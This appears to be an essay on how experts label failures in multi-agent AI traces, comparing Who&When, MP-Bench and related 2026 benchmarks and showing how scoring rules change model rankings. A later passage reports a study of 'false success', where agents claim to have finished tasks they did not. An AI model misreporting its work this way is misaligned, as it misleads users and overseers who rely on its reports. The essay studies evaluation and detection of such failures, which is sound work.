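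Some disagreement comes from missing evidence. The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably find the cause from these logs in at least 21% of the 184 failures in Who&When. They reran the system for one of these failures to recover the missing inputs, which largely removed the ambiguity. This was more useful than recording two diagnoses of the original log, since both would have been guesses. But the annotators who reached an alpha of 0.64 already had the full traces, so missing inputs can't explain their disagreements.

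A clear definition can settle some of the remaining disagreements. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 12, and a second agent, meant to catch such errors, lets it through at step 14. Chen and colleagues blame step 14, because the run was still recoverable until the check failed. Under the definition Zhang and colleagues used for Who&When, step 12 is to blame, because it is the earliest action whose correction would have saved the run. Annotators trained on either rule could agree unanimously among themselves, but the two groups would still name different steps, and a developer could reasonably repair either agent.

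### The case for keeping every diagnosis

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) argues that many failures have several sound diagnoses, because experts have different ideas of how the run should have gone. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. They blame different steps, though neither has misread the trace. Asking which correction would have saved the run does not always settle which step to blame either. If correcting either step 4 or step 9 would have been enough, choosing the earlier one is only a convention.

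Their dataset, MP-Bench, contains 289 traces of agents working together on general assistant and web tasks. Three experts, whom the team hired after interviews and trial annotations, independently read every trace and marked each step as correct or incorrect. For each incorrect step, they also wrote why it was wrong and what the agent should have done instead. The work took about 346 hours in total, or 72 minutes per trace.

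Of the steps that at least one expert marked as incorrect, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. These shares imply a positive agreement of 48%, which means that when one expert marked a step as incorrect, any other expert also did so about half the time.

In and colleagues take this as evidence that experts have different perspectives. That may explain some of it, but many steps would also get a single flag if some experts were stricter than others, or if each expert overlooked different errors. Strictness is especially likely to matter here because the written instructions told the experts to mark every incorrect action, including each repetition of the same fault, whereas the paper describes the marked steps as "failure-inducing". Two experts could agree entirely about what made a run fail and still flag different minor mistakes.

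### Scoring models against several experts

MP-Bench ranks the steps of each trace by the share of experts who flagged them. A model reads the trace three times, listing the faulty steps each time, and its own ranking orders the steps by how often it listed them. To compare the two rankings, In and colleagues use normalised discounted cumulative gain, a measure from research on search engines. A step earns more credit the more experts flagged it and the higher the model ranked it. The score is the model's total credit divided by the credit for a perfect ranking, so 1 is the maximum.

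On Who&When, the best method found the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. On MP-Bench, most models scored far above a random ranking, and In and colleagues conclude that the earlier results came from Who&When's single label, not from a lack of ability. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it also used newer models, different traces and a different measure, and let the models name several steps. Isolating the effect of the single label would require scoring the same answers under both labelling schemes. One model, o3-mini, also failed to beat a random ranking on two measures. On automatically assembled teams of agents, with credit proportional to the number of experts who marked a step, it scored 0.409 for its top five steps and 0.398 for its whole ranking, compared with 0.415 for a random ranking in both cases.

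For the same reason, MP-Bench can't show whether the order of the models changes when several labels replace one. It does show that the order depends on how much credit a model gets for steps that few experts flagged. The table gives scores on traces from a hand-designed system. The first column covers only the top five steps and gives extra weight to those that several experts flagged. The second covers the whole ranking of steps and gives credit in proportion to the number of experts who flagged each one.

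| Model | Top five steps, extra weight for shared flags | Whole ranking, proportional credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.440 | 0.571 |
| o3-mini | 0.437 | 0.444 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.431 | 0.496 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.425 | 0.541 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.375 | 0.553 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.294 | 0.389 |
| Random ranking | 0.128 | 0.223 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first in both columns, but o3-mini falls from second to fifth and GPT-5.1 rises from fifth to second. A team that cares only about the most obvious faults would therefore choose a different second-best model from a team that wants a complete list of possible faults. The measure is also limited as a guide to debugging, because it doesn't penalize a model for adding false alarms at the bottom of its list.

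In and colleagues suggest that running a model several times captures different experts' perspectives. If so, making the runs almost identical by setting the temperature to 0 should lower the score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell only from 0.592 to 0.587 and GPT-5.1's stayed at 0.552, although Qwen3-8B's fell from 0.455 to 0.389. Combining different models helped more than rerunning one. On the hand-designed system, three different models with one run each scored 0.48 to 0.50, while the same models scored 0.37 to 0.44 when each ran three times alone. The mixture might have captured more perspectives or simply cancelled out more mistakes.

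### One trace and two scores

An invented example shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Five experts read a failed trace; three choose step 4 and two choose step 9. Two model judges then each read it ten times.

| | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 9 | Score against the majority label | Score against the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0% | 60% | 40% | | |
| Judge A | 40% | 60% | 0% | 1 | 0.6 |
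| Judge B | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0 | 0.8 |

The majority label is step 4. Judge A names it most often and gets full marks, while Judge B most often names step 9 and gets none. The score against the distribution is the sum, over all steps, of the smaller of the experts' share and the judge's share. Judge B scores higher on this measure, with 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, because all of its answers match at least two experts. Judge A scores 0.6 because four of its ten readings named a step that no expert chose.

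The second score isn't always fairer. A judge that named step 4 every time would also get 0.6, less than Judge B, even though most of the experts agreed with its answer. If the two experts who chose step 9 had missed a line in the trace, Judge B would earn marks for repeating their mistake.

Five experts are also too few to estimate either score precisely. If 60% of all qualified experts would choose step 4 and the rest step 9, a majority of another panel of five would choose step 9 32% of the time. Publishing the 3–2 count, rather than only "step 4", lets readers see that another panel might have reached a different result.

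The count doesn't show whether the experts would have accepted the other step, because each had to choose only one. Three of them may have firmly rejected step 9 and two firmly rejected step 4, or all five may have found both steps acceptable and picked one because the form required it. The second situation is called rating indeterminacy, meaning that a single rater finds more than one answer acceptable. A team can tell the two apart by asking experts to mark every answer they would accept. Step 9 would get two marks out of five in the first case and all five in the second, so in the second case a judge that named it should lose no credit.

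### Telling error from a second good answer

The wider argument for keeping disagreement comes from research on language data. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, criticises the habit of treating differences between annotators as noise. She argues that genuine variation can come from disagreement, subjective judgements or questions with several plausible answers, and that it affects how researchers collect data, train models and evaluate them.

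As In and colleagues point out, much of the later work on this idea concerns socially subjective labels such as hate speech, where people's values differ. Personal values have less influence on judgments of whether an agent misread a database. Plank's point that several answers can be plausible therefore applies to failure labels more directly than her point about subjectivity does, and it applies to some labels more than others. Experts can reasonably disagree about which step is most worth fixing, but usually not about whether an order is in the database.

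Statistical models can help separate sources of variation in labels, such as item difficulty, annotator bias and passing noise. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, which treats labelling as a form of measurement. Their framework includes a check on whether a task is better described by one shared truth or by a separate truth for each annotator.

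For agent traces, a simpler test would be to show each expert the others' reasons and let them revise their labels privately. Experts who had overlooked something could withdraw their labels, so any remaining disagreement would be better evidence than the original disagreement that a trace has several good diagnoses. MP-Bench has the written reasons, but its experts never reconsidered their labels. The TraceElephant annotators reconsidered theirs, but they had to reach unanimity, so even a well-founded disagreement could not remain.

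### Leaving out the ambiguous traces

Many teams remove the traces on which people might reasonably differ, rather than settling the hard cases or keeping all the labels. This makes sense when the task itself is broken. It also raises agreement, because the remaining traces are easier, so the agreement rate no longer describes the full collection.

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) test whether agents notice and respond to risks. They cut a trace short at a risky moment, have a model write the next thought and action, and ask other models to judge the result. To check these judges, three people labelled each item in a sample of 251, and the team later dropped eight items. In four, the user's request was too unclear to label, so the team also removed those scenarios from the benchmark. The other four had several defensible labels, and the team removed them only from the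 validation sample.

The judges matched the final human labels on 76.5% of items. That figure also leaves out 17 items on which the five judges tied. Counting the ties as mismatches gives 71.2%, and adding the eight dropped items as mismatches gives 68.9%. The last figure is too low, since an item with several defensible labels has no single correct answer, but the ties lowered the match rate more than the dropped items did. When all five judges agreed, they matched the human labels on 97.7% of items. When they split but one label got the most votes, they matched on only 63.6%.

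Removing the unclear requests also makes the benchmark slightly less like real use. Users send unclear requests, and a careful agent may be right to ask what they meant.

The exclusion was much larger in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), which studies false success, where an agent claims to have finished a task when it hasn't. A program searched the agent's closing message in 1,730 failed customer-service runs for phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully", and phrases that admit failure, such as "I cannot". It labelled runs with only the first kind as false successes (35.6%) and runs with only the second as honest failures (43.5%). The remaining 361 runs (20.9%) had both kinds or neither, and the program labelled them ambiguous.

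To validate the labels, Advani sampled 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, and left out the ambiguous class, reasoning that disputes about the truth would not be meaningful there. A human reader agreed with the program on 91.5% of the 200 runs, with a reported kappa of 0.86. Of the 17 runs they disagreed on, the reader called 11 ambiguous. Removing those 11 as well would raise agreement to 96.8% without improving the labels.

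A run that a phrase search can't classify may be clear to a person. For example, an agent that writes "Your money is on its way" has claimed success without using any of the listed phrases. The program would be right on about 72% of all the failures if people found none of the 361 runs ambiguous, and on about 93% if they found all of them ambiguous. The validation sample can't narrow that range. It also leaves the rate of false success uncertain, because that rate would rise from 35.6% to 56.5% if all the ambiguous runs were false successes.

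The narrower set of cases also affects later results. Advani trained a small classifier to find false successes. When it flagged a tenth of the runs for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best model judge. Neither method was tested on the failures that the phrase search had called ambiguous, which made up a fifth of the failures in this collection and which a company monitoring its own agent would have to handle.

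A team can avoid most of these problems by keeping "ambiguous" as a label, including ambiguous traces in the validation sample, and reporting agreement with and without them.

### Uses that need one label

Some uses of failure labels require a single answer. A program that rewinds a failed run has to restart it from a particular step, a manager who assigns a fault to one developer has to pick an agent or component, and a success rate requires a pass or a fail for each run. For these uses, resolving disagreements through discussion or a written tie-break rule is better than leaving the choice to whoever reads the data next.

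A developer deciding what to fix is often better off with several diagnoses. If three experts suggest fixing the search and two suggest fixing the final check, the developer can try both, or choose the one that takes less work. Tests of model judges should also accept every defensible answer, so that a judge isn't marked wrong for giving one that the majority didn't choose.

Estimating failure rates doesn't require a single label per trace, and majority labels can distort the rates badly. Suppose that on each of 100 failed runs, three experts blame a planning error and two blame poor checking. Majority labels would attribute all 100 failures to planning. Counting each run as 0.6 of a planning error and 0.4 of a checking error would give 60% and 40%. Training a verifier on these fractions also teaches it to be less certain about disputed runs than about clear ones.

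Keeping several labels takes more work only if the team would otherwise have had one person read each trace. With the 346 hours spent on MP-Bench, In and colleagues could have had about three times as many traces labelled by one person each. A team that mainly wants to cover many traces could have several people label a random sample and one person label the rest. Teams that already collect several independent labels, as Chen and colleagues did for at least some traces, can publish them beside the final label with almost no extra work.
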